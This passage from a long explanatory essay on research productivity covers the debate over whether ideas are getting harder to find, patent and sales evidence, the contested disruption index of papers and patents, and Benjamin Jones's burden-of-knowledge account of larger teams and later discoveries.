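Fort and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time to see how its patenting changed when it spent more on research. They measured this as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in patents for each 1 percent change in research spending. It rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in 2012–2016. A doubling of a company's research spending therefore went with about 20 percent more patents in the early period (2^0.26 = 1.20) and about 39 percent more in the later one (2^0.48 = 1.39).

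The elasticity is still below one, so a company that doubles its research gets far less than double the patents. The elasticity is also a correlation, and a promising year may lead a company both to spend more and to patent more. But this effect would have to strengthen over time to produce the upward trend. Fort and colleagues also found flat or rising elasticities with nearly all their other measures of research, such as pay in research laboratories.

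They also checked whether companies patented less over time than expected from their research. They found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 comparisons, but one of these was the most direct comparison, between ordinary patents and research spending. In that comparison, patents grew much more slowly than expected from spending and the rising elasticity. This result gives some support to Bloom and colleagues, but it is hard to interpret by itself because a fitted line that becomes steeper will often also start from a lower point.

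### Growth without a matching rise

If companies still find ideas, something else must explain the slowdown. Fort and colleagues compared growth in each company's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker over five-year periods. An extra 10 percentage points of patent growth went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982, and an extra 3.7 points in 2012–2017. The part of growth in sales per worker that patents, company size and company age did not account for rose until the early 1990s, then fell back close to its starting level.

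In a similar analysis, they divided the growth in patenting companies' total sales into a part that patents predict, a part that hiring predicts, and the rest.

| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5% | 1% | 9% | −15% |
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| 1987–1992 | 27% | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
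| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

(The figures are rounded. Some of the jump in 1987–1992 comes from a change in the statistics, which began to cover finance and real estate.)

Patents predict some growth in every period, and about 27 percent of the total over the four decades. The other factors added a lot to growth before 2007 but reduced it slightly afterward. Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now learn less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest ones have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs, but they did not measure this directly. American companies have also moved manufacturing abroad, so some sales from their research may not appear in the data.

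An essay in the magazine Asterisk, drawing on an earlier draft of this work, argues that the constraint on growth lies in markets. In its hypothetical example, plant breeders produce better seeds every year, but farmers do not buy them. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas. The essay also cites research showing that less productive American companies gained market share from more productive ones, and that companies behind the leaders in their industry have found it harder to catch up.

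This argument fits some cases better than others. Farmers' choices affect average yields, and competition affects a company's sales. But the number of transistors on a chip is an engineering result, and weak competition among chip buyers cannot explain why a doubling took 18 times the research effort. Regulation may have slowed new drugs, but a lack of customers does not explain why there are so few approvals per researcher.

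### What counts as an idea

Both groups can be right about their own data, because Bloom and colleagues measure percentage gains in productivity while Fort and colleagues count patents. If a laboratory produces ten patents every year and each one raises productivity by less than the last, its output is constant when measured in patents but falling when measured in productivity gains.

An advantage of patents is that people can count them without looking at growth. But companies keep some inventions secret, and many useful ideas, such as a better way to run a warehouse, are not inventions. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter most for growth might be unpatented and increasingly hard to find, even if patentable ones are not. The stable link between patents and sales makes them less worried about this, though it cannot show what happened to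 ideas outside the patent system.

The percentage measure has critics too. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. Bloom and colleagues admit that it might have been more accurate to ask in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For chips, the choice of measure reverses the result. With transistors per chip growing at a steady 35 percent a year, an effective researcher in 2014 added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971, even though the 2014 researcher's percentage contribution was an eighteenth as large.

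For the whole economy, it matters much less whether the benchmark is percentage or absolute growth. Because TFP rose a little more than threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, a 41-fold fall in research productivity in percentage terms is still about a twelvefold fall in absolute terms. By either standard, the average researcher was adding less to TFP, unless something other than research was holding TFP back.

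### Why steady idea-finding is not enough

Even if Fort and colleagues are right that companies find patentable ideas at least as easily as before, that alone does not produce runaway growth. If each researcher produces the same number of patents every year, β is 1 for the stock of patents, and the stock's percentage growth declines.

Patents per research dollar rose, which implies a lower β. If the stock of patents had doubled while patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, β would be about 0.4 with λ at one. The estimate could be lower if output were measured per researcher, because adjusting for pay would make the rise larger. Patent counts alone therefore can't easily rule out a β near zero, but a runaway with a fixed workforce would need β to be below zero.

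More patents would also have to lead to more growth. In the table above, the growth predicted from patents varies between 1 and 4 percent per five-year period, with no upward trend, although research spending nearly tripled. Fort and colleagues explain that more research can raise the number of new patents each year without raising the percentage growth of the stock of patents.

Their estimates also allow a rough calculation for a single company that spends a constant share of its sales on research. In the most recent period, 1 percent more research goes with about 0.48 percent more patents, and 1 percent more patents with about 0.37 percent more sales per worker. The product of these figures is 0.18, so an extra 10 percent of research would pay for only about 1.8 percent more research in the next round and about 0.3 percent more in the round after that.

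New patents per year would then be proportional to the existing stock raised to the power 0.18, far below the power of one needed for exponential growth. This calculation leaves out what companies learn from each other, the main source of lasting growth in Romer's model. Runaway growth would require these spillovers to supply most of the feedback, and Fort and colleagues suspect they have weakened.

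### Less able researchers and shorter-lived ideas

Output per researcher can also fall because of changes in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people tend to choose research first, so the sector has to recruit people with less talent for research as it expands. Using earnings data, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers has fallen substantially.

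Suppose a field's 100 best researchers each find one idea a year, and the field then hires 100 more who each find half an idea. The field's output rises from 100 to 150 ideas a year, but output per researcher falls by a quarter, even though ideas have not become harder to find.

The wage adjustment that Bloom and colleagues use should capture some of this, but only if pay reflects talent for research. When they assume faster wage growth, the national β falls from 3.1 to 2.5, which suggests that the quality of researchers matters but does not explain most of the decline. Ekerdt and Wu attribute more of the decline to researcher quality. In one version of their work, allowing for selection nearly doubles the long-run growth of income per person that semi-endogenous models predict.

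They call the effect transitional because it lasts only while research takes a growing share of the workforce. Once that share levels off, the effect should stop lowering average ability. The finding suggests a better future for human-driven research than a β of 3.1 does, but the growth rate, even if doubled, would still be zero if the number of researchers stopped growing. The finding also makes a sudden expansion of the research workforce less promising, since the additional researchers would on average be less able than the present ones.

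Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, agree with Fort and colleagues that ideas are not getting harder to find. They found that American manufacturers' returns from their own research have risen. They attribute slow national growth to new technology making competitors' technology obsolete sooner than it used to. If one company's invention adds $10 million to its own output but makes equipment or knowledge worth $7 million to its rivals useless, the economy gains only $3 million. Each company then has good reason to spend more on research, even though total output grows slowly.

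### Stagnation and its critics

Bloom and colleagues' results became central to a wider argument about whether progress has already slowed. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy attributes much of their paper's fame to its finding that, in very different fields, each improvement takes more and more research.

The economist Robert Gordon is the most pessimistic. He holds that the inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. In his 2016 history of American growth, he treated the rapid productivity growth of 1996–2004 as a temporary exception. He expected growth to return, at best, to the slower rates of 1973–1996. Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued in 2011 that Americans had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of modern history. But he considered the stagnation a phase, and predicted in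 his book's subtitle that the country would eventually feel better.

Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* lists several signs of the slowdown, including fewer blockbuster drugs, fewer breakthrough patents than at their peak, and slower growth in output per person. The evidence on drugs and patents is less clear than it looks. Bloom and colleagues found that 2014 and 2015 were among the best years on record for new drug approvals. In the data of Fort and colleagues, breakthrough patents did not decline steadily. They surged to an exceptional peak with the personal computer and the internet, fell sharply, and had begun to recover by the end of the data.

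Some economists reply that the statistics miss much of what recent technology has given people. Online maps and encyclopedias, for example, are free to use, so they add little to measured output. This gap may be real, but it can explain a slowdown only if it has grown, because older statistics also missed a great deal, such as much of the benefit of antibiotics.

Errors in measured growth would have to be enormous to reverse the finding that research productivity has fallen. Even if true TFP growth in the 2000s was twice the official figure, and the figure for the 1930s was right, research productivity still fell about 20-fold. Better statistics on free services would not change the results for chips, crop yields or drug approvals, which do not depend on measures of national output.

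Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find. In *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, he argues that this alone need not stop growth, because people can put more effort into finding ideas, as they did in the twentieth century. Chip density, for example, kept doubling for four decades because the industry kept adding researchers.

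A research brief on the Bloom study from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2017) compares ideas with oil. Geologists have often predicted that oil production would peak, but companies then found more oil under the sea or in shale, at a higher cost. Likewise, the number of ideas left matters less than what it costs to find them and how much people are willing to pay. In accounting terms, the brief attributes slow productivity growth to research effort that did not rise fast enough.

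In the national estimates, where β is 3.1, research effort would have had to grow by 5.1 percent a year to hold TFP growth at 1.64 percent a year. It actually grew by 4.3 percent a year, and TFP growth slowly declined. Holding TFP growth at twice 1.64 percent would require effort to grow by about 10 percent a year, doubling every seven years. A runaway would require research effort to grow at an ever-increasing rate.

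## Counts of papers and patents, and measures of their disruptiveness

Much research affects the economy only after many years, if at all, so productivity figures miss a good part of it. Another way to measure research is to count what scientists publish. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, did this in two books, published in 1961 and 1963, and found that the scientific literature had grown exponentially since the first journals appeared in the 1660s. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, gives Price's estimate of the doubling time as 10 to 15 years, or about 5 to 7 percent growth a year.

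Price expected this growth to level off along an S-curve, because science was growing faster than the population that supplied its scientists. Without a slowdown, he joked, there would eventually be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. If the world had ten million researchers among eight billion people, and the number of researchers grew by 5 percent a year while the population grew by 1 percent, everyone would be a researcher in about 170 years.

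Growth in the number of publications has not levelled off yet. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined publication counts from four databases and found average growth of 4.10 percent a year over the modern era. Their best model splits the record into five periods with different growth rates. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) had found three periods, each with about three times the growth rate of the one before.

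| What they counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications in four databases | whole modern era | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Publications in four databases | since 1945 | about 5% | 14 years |
| Older works that recent papers cite | to the mid-18th century | under 1% | over 70 years |
| Older works that recent papers cite | to the interwar years | 2–3% | 23–35 years |
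| Older works that recent papers cite | to 2012 | 8–9% | 8–9 years |

The doubling times in the last three rows shrink, as they would under hyperbolic growth, but a count of cited works undercounts older papers because scientists gradually stop citing them. If the number of works still cited falls by about 3 percent with each year of age, a literature that grows by 5 percent a year will seem to grow by 8.5 percent. The direct counts suggest that growth sped up between the seventeenth century and the twentieth and has been roughly exponential since 1945.

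### Why papers are a poor measure of knowledge

Some of the recent growth occurred only because the databases now cover more countries and include conference papers and preprints. Some consists of worthless articles that "paper mills" mass-produce and sell to researchers who need publications, although Sobkowicz thinks these distort the totals only to a limited extent. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a check in which Matt Spick and colleagues compared the number of papers analysing 36 large health datasets with the number projected from the trend before 2023. They suspect that people are using AI to produce formulaic papers in bulk, so the newest counts may not reflect human-driven research.

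Honest researchers also have reasons to publish more papers without discovering more. Universities and funders reward long publication lists, which encourages researchers to split one result across several articles. The information scientist Vincent Larivière calculates that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023 (Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). That is growth of 2.6 percent a year, about half the literature's usual growth rate. The average researcher probably did not discover twice as much in 2023 as in 1996.

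Published results are also not always correct. In a large psychology project that Sobkowicz cites, other teams tried to reproduce 97 published findings and succeeded with only 36. Even if every paper were sound, a count would give the discovery of DNA's structure the same weight as a minor correction to a data table.

### The disruption index

The disruption index is an attempt to tell these apart using citations. It assumes that a paper which changes its field makes earlier work unnecessary, so later authors cite the new paper and stop citing its predecessors. The formula is

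(a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b is the number that cite it together with something from its reference list, and c is the number that cite something from its reference list but not the paper itself. The score runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to +1. Researchers usually count citations over the first five years.

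Suppose paper P cites two older papers, A and B. In the next five years, five papers cite P but not A or B, two cite P together with A, and three cite A or B but not P. P's score is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. The table shows how the score changes in other cases.

| Case | P only (a) | P and a predecessor (b) | Predecessor only (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| P replaces A and B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
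| People use P alongside A and B | 1 | 8 | 1 | −0.7 |
| P is received as in the example, but A and B are famous | 5 | 2 | 93 | 0.03 |
| The example, but the database has lost P's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows matter for the dispute described below. P's contribution is the same in both as in the example, but the score changes from 0.3 to almost zero in one row and to the maximum in the other.

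Disruptiveness scores also don't measure importance. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that a 1983 patent on inserting DNA into mammalian cells scored near the top. A 1970 paper by David Baltimore scored near the bottom, although it reported the discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA from RNA, and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. The geneticist George Church and his co-author Juergen Eckhardt cited these examples as paradoxes.

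The index may work worst in the social sciences. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarizes a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who think that a high score there often means an author has relabeled an old idea or failed to cite earlier work. They argue that disruption is the wrong thing to look for where knowledge mostly accumulates.

### A falling average and a steady number

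Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. Their 2023 article in *Nature* reported that scores fell steeply in every broad field. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the average score of papers fell by around 90 percent, to values close to zero. The average for patents fell by about 80 percent between 1980 and 2010.

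The same article also found, less famously, that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed roughly constant. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of 41 million papers with a similar result. The share of papers with a disruptiveness score above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers was stable.

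The number of highly disruptive papers can hold steady while their share falls, because the total number of papers is growing. At 5 percent growth a year, the number of papers published annually rises 24-fold between 1945 and 2010. If the number of highly disruptive ones stays the same, their share falls by 96 percent. The average disruptiveness score would also fall by 96 percent if all the other papers scored about zero, even though there were as many major advances each year as before.

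### Papers without references

On 12 August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues about works with a score of exactly 1. The 2023 data contained around 970,000 such papers and 142,000 such patents, according to The Economist, and most got their score because the database listed no references for them. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Databases are more likely to lack the references of older publications, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

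A few percent of papers can have this much influence because most scores are so close to zero. By the original team's figures, papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3 percent of the sample and added 0.043 to the average score, which was 0.040. Vincent Ginis, who led the Brussels research, says that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. He concludes that the 2023 result gives no reliable basis for a claim about the trend, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

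The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, had posted a reply to an earlier version of the critique in 2025, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They took the critics' preferred database, SciSciNet, and removed every paper without references. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, research team size rose by 28 points over that period and international collaboration by 7.

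They also objected to the critics' data. A fifth of the works in the sample that they could match to another database were not research. These included millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such works naturally have no references. Their share of the sample fell from 40 percent in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010, so they could produce the trend that Holst and colleagues blamed on missing data. The critics had also checked 100 papers by hand. Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 article, contained 48 of these papers and listed references for 45 of the 48.

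Holst replied that he and his colleagues had reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that their criticism holds there too. Funk says they reconstructed it improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Web of Science is a commercial database and the original team was not allowed to share its records. Curry and Waltman, who work on research policy, don't take a side and blame closed data for much of the difficulty.

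In their reply, Park and colleagues ran the critics' own statistical model on the Web of Science data and found that the disruptiveness score of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They stress that this is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But it is less than a quarter of the falls they reported in 2023, which were from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the model also adjusts for changes in citation practice. Disruptiveness probably did decline, but by much less than the 2023 figures suggested.

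Patent data had a similar problem. The usual digital records of American patents begin in 1976, so patents from the late 1970s seem to have few predecessors. When a study in the inventory by Wu and colleagues added the older references, the decline in disruptiveness was smaller, and the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.

### Longer reference lists

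A second problem would remain even if the records were perfect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that the index falls as the volume of research grows, whether or not research becomes less original. More papers appear each year, and each one cites more earlier papers. If paper P in the example had cited 20 older papers instead of two, and each of them attracted as many citations as before, c would rise from 3 to 30 and P's score would fall from 0.3 to 0.08. A longer reference list also makes it more likely that a paper citing P will happen to cite one of P's predecessors, which moves papers from a to b.

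Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found trends no larger than noise. Disruptiveness may even have risen after 2005. Wu and colleagues answer that the steepest decline came before 1995, and that the analysis left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may be the disruptive ones.

Park and colleagues have tried to remove the effect of growing reference lists by shuffling citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. If the index falls only because reference lists grow, it should fall just as much in the shuffled network. Holst and colleagues ran this comparison and saw the average fall in both networks. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling leaves c almost unchanged, so the two curves must resemble each other. When they omitted c from the index, it still declined in the real network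 but stayed flat in the shuffled one. This is a fair answer to the objection about c, but omitting c changes what the index measures, because c reflects continued use of the older work.

### The inventory of 105 studies

Measures that do not use citations should avoid both problems. The inventory that Wu and colleagues published in February 2026 includes several. One study of the wording of American patents found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Other studies tracked how often leading companies lose their position to rivals, or how closely new car models resemble earlier ones.

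The inventory lists 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline. Its compilers searched for works that cite any of four well-known articles on disruption, which produced 1,587 candidates, and added others by hand. They kept studies that gave evidence on trends over time, whatever the direction, and that either used an established disruption index or discussed disruption explicitly. The search did not cover research on novelty or breakthroughs in general.

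Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five compilers. At least seven of the 105 studies have one of the three as an author, including the 2023 article and the reply to its critics. The inventory also counts an early version of the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline, because its corrected estimates still slope downward. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, refers to more than 100 independent studies, but twenty of them use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. If that database lacks old references, all twenty share the error. Some entries have little bearing on science, such as those on Japanese woodblock prints and forró, a style of Brazilian dance music.

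The exceptions to the decline are more informative. Disruptiveness has risen in fetal surgery since 1975 and in AI research since 2014, when deep learning became the dominant method. Economics papers that use machine learning became more disruptive after 2010. In the life sciences, one study found that disruptiveness fell steeply between 1930 and 1950 and stayed near zero for half a century from about 1970, with modest growth since 2000. The compilers argue that if the decline were only an artefact, it would appear in every field, so the exceptions support the general finding. This argument is only partly convincing, because a field that has just changed its methods has few relevant earlier papers to cite, which would also raise the index mechanically.

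Text measures do not all agree either. A study of more than six million patents found that the citation index fell steadily, while a measure based on wording rose and fell with the economy. Fort and colleagues saw a similar surge and fall in the patents they classed as breakthroughs, and patents per research dollar rose.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, including Funk, took a different approach to 34 million papers in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025). They drew a network of research topics and connected two topics when a paper first combined them. Sometimes a new connection closes a ring of topics with nothing in the middle, which marks a gap for others to fill. For example, Leonard Adleman opened a gap in 1994 with a paper that used DNA molecules to solve a routing problem, and other researchers filled it in 1997. Fewer than 1 percent of papers open a gap. Their share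 rose until about 1930 and then declined until 2020. But the share rises and falls in the same way when a computer assigns topics to papers at random, so part of the decline must come from the way such networks fill up.

Curry (2026) reports in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved by October 2026. Funk himself is ambivalent about citation data, which he calls "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

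### How large fields settle on their leading papers

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014, to explain why more papers might bring less change. They compared years when a subject was small with years when it was large. As subjects grew, the share of disruptive papers fell from about 49 percent to 13 percent. The most-cited papers also kept their rank for longer and drew a larger share of all citations.

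Their explanation is that researchers have limited attention. In a field with a few hundred papers a year, people can read most of what is new, and a good idea spreads from one group to the next. In a field with a hundred thousand, nobody can read most of them, so readers fall back on the papers everybody knows, and referees want to see how a new submission relates to those. An author with a really different idea then has trouble getting it noticed, however good it is, because so many other papers arrive at the same time.

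In the idea production function, this would lower λ. Hiring more researchers in a large field would add many papers but little progress, and could even slow the field down. This explanation is more hopeful than a shortage of discoveries, because smaller fields or better ways of finding good papers could help. It also offers another way to interpret a recent encouraging result. *Studies making lasting paradigm shifts are on the rise* (Brainard, 2025) reports a rise in the share of "persistently disruptive" papers, which displace earlier work and are not displaced in turn. The study behind the article, which is in the inventory, found that the share has risen mainly because later papers have become less likely to displace them. A paper may therefore last because it was right, or because its field has stopped replacing its leading papers.

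Chu and Evans cannot fully separate the two. They measure the share of disruptive papers with the index that Petersen and colleagues criticised, and long reference lists and famous earlier papers lower that index most in large fields. The stability of the most-cited papers is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the index. However, scientists often cite a famous paper out of habit while taking their ideas from newer ones.

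### What a steady flow of major advances means for growth

If each major advance raises productivity by the same percentage, a constant number of them each year produces steady exponential growth. Science has not collapsed, but it is not speeding up. If the number of advances per year stayed constant while American research effort rose 23-fold, as Bloom and colleagues measured, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold, which is not very far from their estimate of a 41-fold fall.

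The record looks better than this if the objections are right. If missing references inflated the scores of old papers, fewer of the early papers were truly "highly disruptive", and the true number has risen since. Longer reference lists also suggest a rise, because they make it harder for a paper of the same merit to get a high score. In the most favourable case, the share of major advances never fell, and their number grew 24-fold between 1945 and 2010, in line with the literature.

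Such a rise would still depend on a growing workforce, and it should be visible in the economy. If each advance had continued to raise productivity by the same percentage, TFP growth would have risen from 1.6 percent a year to nearly 40 percent. Instead, it slowed. So either the number of major advances rose far less than the number of papers, or the typical advance added much less to productivity than before.

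## Specialisation, teams and experiments on group size

Advances may add less to productivity than they used to because good ideas are scarcer, or because each researcher contributes less to the search. Researchers have to learn what others discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) makes this argument and works out its consequences in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008).

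### More education or narrower expertise

In Jones's model, people choose between ordinary work and a career as an innovator. Innovators pick an area such as aircraft or drugs and decide how much of the underlying knowledge to learn. An aircraft designer might study fluid mechanics and leave materials science to a colleague. Developing an idea takes all the knowledge in the area, so if each innovator covers a third of it, a team needs three people. Broader knowledge makes a person more inventive but takes more education to acquire.

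The growth rate in the model has the familiar form λn/β, with

β = 1 − φ + ω(δ − 1/ε).

The exponent φ measures how much advances in technology directly help each innovator, and ω measures how much her output depends on the breadth of her knowledge. The parameter δ sets how fast the field deepens as technology advances, and ε measures how steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned.

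Suppose φ = 1, as in Romer's model, with ω = 1, δ = 1.5 and ε = 2. When technology doubles, the field becomes 2.8 times as deep. Innovators are twice as rich and spend twice as much on education, which gives them 1.4 times as much knowledge. The share of the field each one knows therefore halves, and teams double in size. The burden of knowledge raises β from 0 to 1.

Education costs money in this model but no time, so people can buy more of it without limit. If they could not learn more than their predecessors, each would cover a share of the field 2.8 times smaller after a doubling, and β would be 1.5. If instead fields did not get deeper (δ = 0) and people could still buy more education, β would be −0.5 and growth would run away. Jones excludes that case by assumption because he is looking for a steady growth path. His model explains how the burden of knowledge raises β, but it cannot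 show that β is positive.

### Inventors' careers

Jones tested the model's predictions about inventors on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

| | Change over time | Where knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33 | more |
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | almost the same |
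| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in another field | down about 6% per decade | lower |

Team size rose in all 36 technological categories, and field switching fell in 34 of them. The evidence on age is weaker. Patents do not list birth dates, so Jones took them from a website that matched names and postcodes to public records. He found dates for about 7.5 percent of American inventors, and most of these had at some point patented independently of an employer. The rise in age also appears only among those who began young, and Jones found no trend in age groups starting at 35.

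The similarity of ages across fields surprised him. The average drug patent had 2.91 inventors and the average patent on amusement devices 1.41, yet in 31 of the 36 categories people first patented at about 29. In the model, people avoid a field that demands more education for the same reward. With fewer competitors, the reward in that field rises until it matches the others. Innovators then get the same amount of education in every field and cope with deeper fields by specialising.

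Jones's strongest argument combines age with specialisation. If people study for longer but the amount to learn has not changed, their knowledge should become broader. If each person instead learns 10 percent more than before but covers 10 percent less of the field, the field must have become about 22 percent deeper (1.1/0.9).

### Great achievements at later ages

Jones also studied Nobel laureates and the inventors of major technologies in *Age and Great Invention* (2008). Their average age at the time of their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population explains part of this, since a country with more 50-year-olds will have more 50-year-old discoverers. After adjusting for this with American census data, Jones attributed about 60 percent of the rise to changes in when people do their best work. He estimated that these innovators typically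 began productive research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the later start by staying productive longer.

Jones estimates that starting later cut an innovator's lifetime potential by 30 percent, while the average research worker's contribution to productivity fell by 70 percent. He calls this nearly half of the decline. But successive losses multiply, so it would take more than three losses of 30 percent to produce one of 70 percent, and more than ten to produce the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues measured. Late starts are therefore a minor cause, unless narrower expertise has also made researchers much less productive during their working years.

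The world wars provide a test of whether training is necessary. Future laureates who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when war broke out in 1914 or 1939 finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though Jones found little such delay after the First. People seem to have had to make up the training they missed.

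Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, compared 525 laureates in three sciences by the date of their prize-winning work.

| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The averages for the most recent period may still change. According to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, winners have waited an average of about 17 years for their prize, so many discoveries made after 1985 had not yet won by 2008, when Jones and Weinberg's data end.

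The share of physicists who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31 percent in 1923, while physicists were developing quantum mechanics, and then fell. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, but two years later he produced the first full version of the new theory. Physicists also finished their doctorates younger in this period and cited more recent work. Even established physicists turned to newer papers, so the change was not only due to young people entering the field. The age pattern arose partly because physics became more theoretical, and theorists make their great discoveries about four years earlier than experimenters, but it also appears within each group.

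### Job queues, grants and other explanations

Scientists may also start late because they have to wait for jobs and money. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research. Researchers with a PhD received their first NIH grant as a project leader at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. The average rose by more than two years per decade, over three times as fast as inventors' age at first patent. A biologist who could run a laboratory at 32 may spend another decade in postdoctoral posts because older scientists hold the grants.

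Funding rules could narrow research too. Sobkowicz cites a field experiment in which evaluators gave the most novel grant proposals lower ratings. Such ratings reward researchers for staying close to what reviewers know. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues that decaying institutions can explain larger teams, narrower careers and ageing among researchers just as well as accumulated knowledge can. Wu and colleagues list the burden of knowledge among many proposed causes of declining disruptiveness, none of which has emerged as definitive.

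Academic rules do not easily explain several of the age patterns. Inventors do not need a grant or a professorship to patent something, yet age at first patent rose under every type of patent owner, including companies. Prize-winning economists also did their best work later, although they rarely needed large grants. Nor do grants explain why physicists became younger in the 1920s and chemists did not. Longer lives are also an unlikely cause, because a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that age. The long wait for a first grant in American medicine probably is largely institutional, but the slower rise among inventors fits the burden of knowledge better.

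The growth of teams is even more open to interpretation. Adams, Black and colleagues (2004) found in *Scientific Teams and Institutional Collaborations* that the number of authors per paper at 110 leading American universities rose by 50 percent between 1981 and 1999. Other researchers found that teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering over the second half of the twentieth century. Email and cheap travel make it easier to work together, researchers have to share particle accelerators, and laboratories now list people as authors whom they once thanked in a footnote. A scientist who has to publish often can also spread the risk by joining several projects. Team size may also affect what research achieves, since small teams are more likely to disrupt a field and large ones to develop it.

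### Soviet mathematics after 1990

These causes would be easier to separate if the stock of knowledge jumped suddenly in some fields but not others, while email and travel costs changed equally in all of them. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to this. Soviet mathematicians were world leaders in subjects such as partial differential equations, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few Western colleagues read Russian. After 1990 their results quickly became available abroad. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such questions.

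Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis used this episode to test Jones's theory in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). Their working paper, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), compares the three subfields of theoretical mathematics in which Soviet researchers were strongest with the three in which they were weakest. It covers 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010 and excludes any with a Soviet author. In the Soviet-strong subfields, the average number of authors rose 33 percent, from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards. In the others it rose 23 percent, from 1.26 to 1.55. The release of Soviet knowledge was thus associated with teams about 8 percent larger than they would otherwise have been.

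Authors in the Soviet-strong subfields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more. The number of topics they published on over five years fell by 7 percent relative to the other group. The fall was only 1 percent when the same people were compared over time, so much of it came from changes in who was publishing. Agrawal and colleagues found the same growth in teams in Japanese journals, although Japan received few Soviet mathematicians. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that competition for jobs pushed people into teams.

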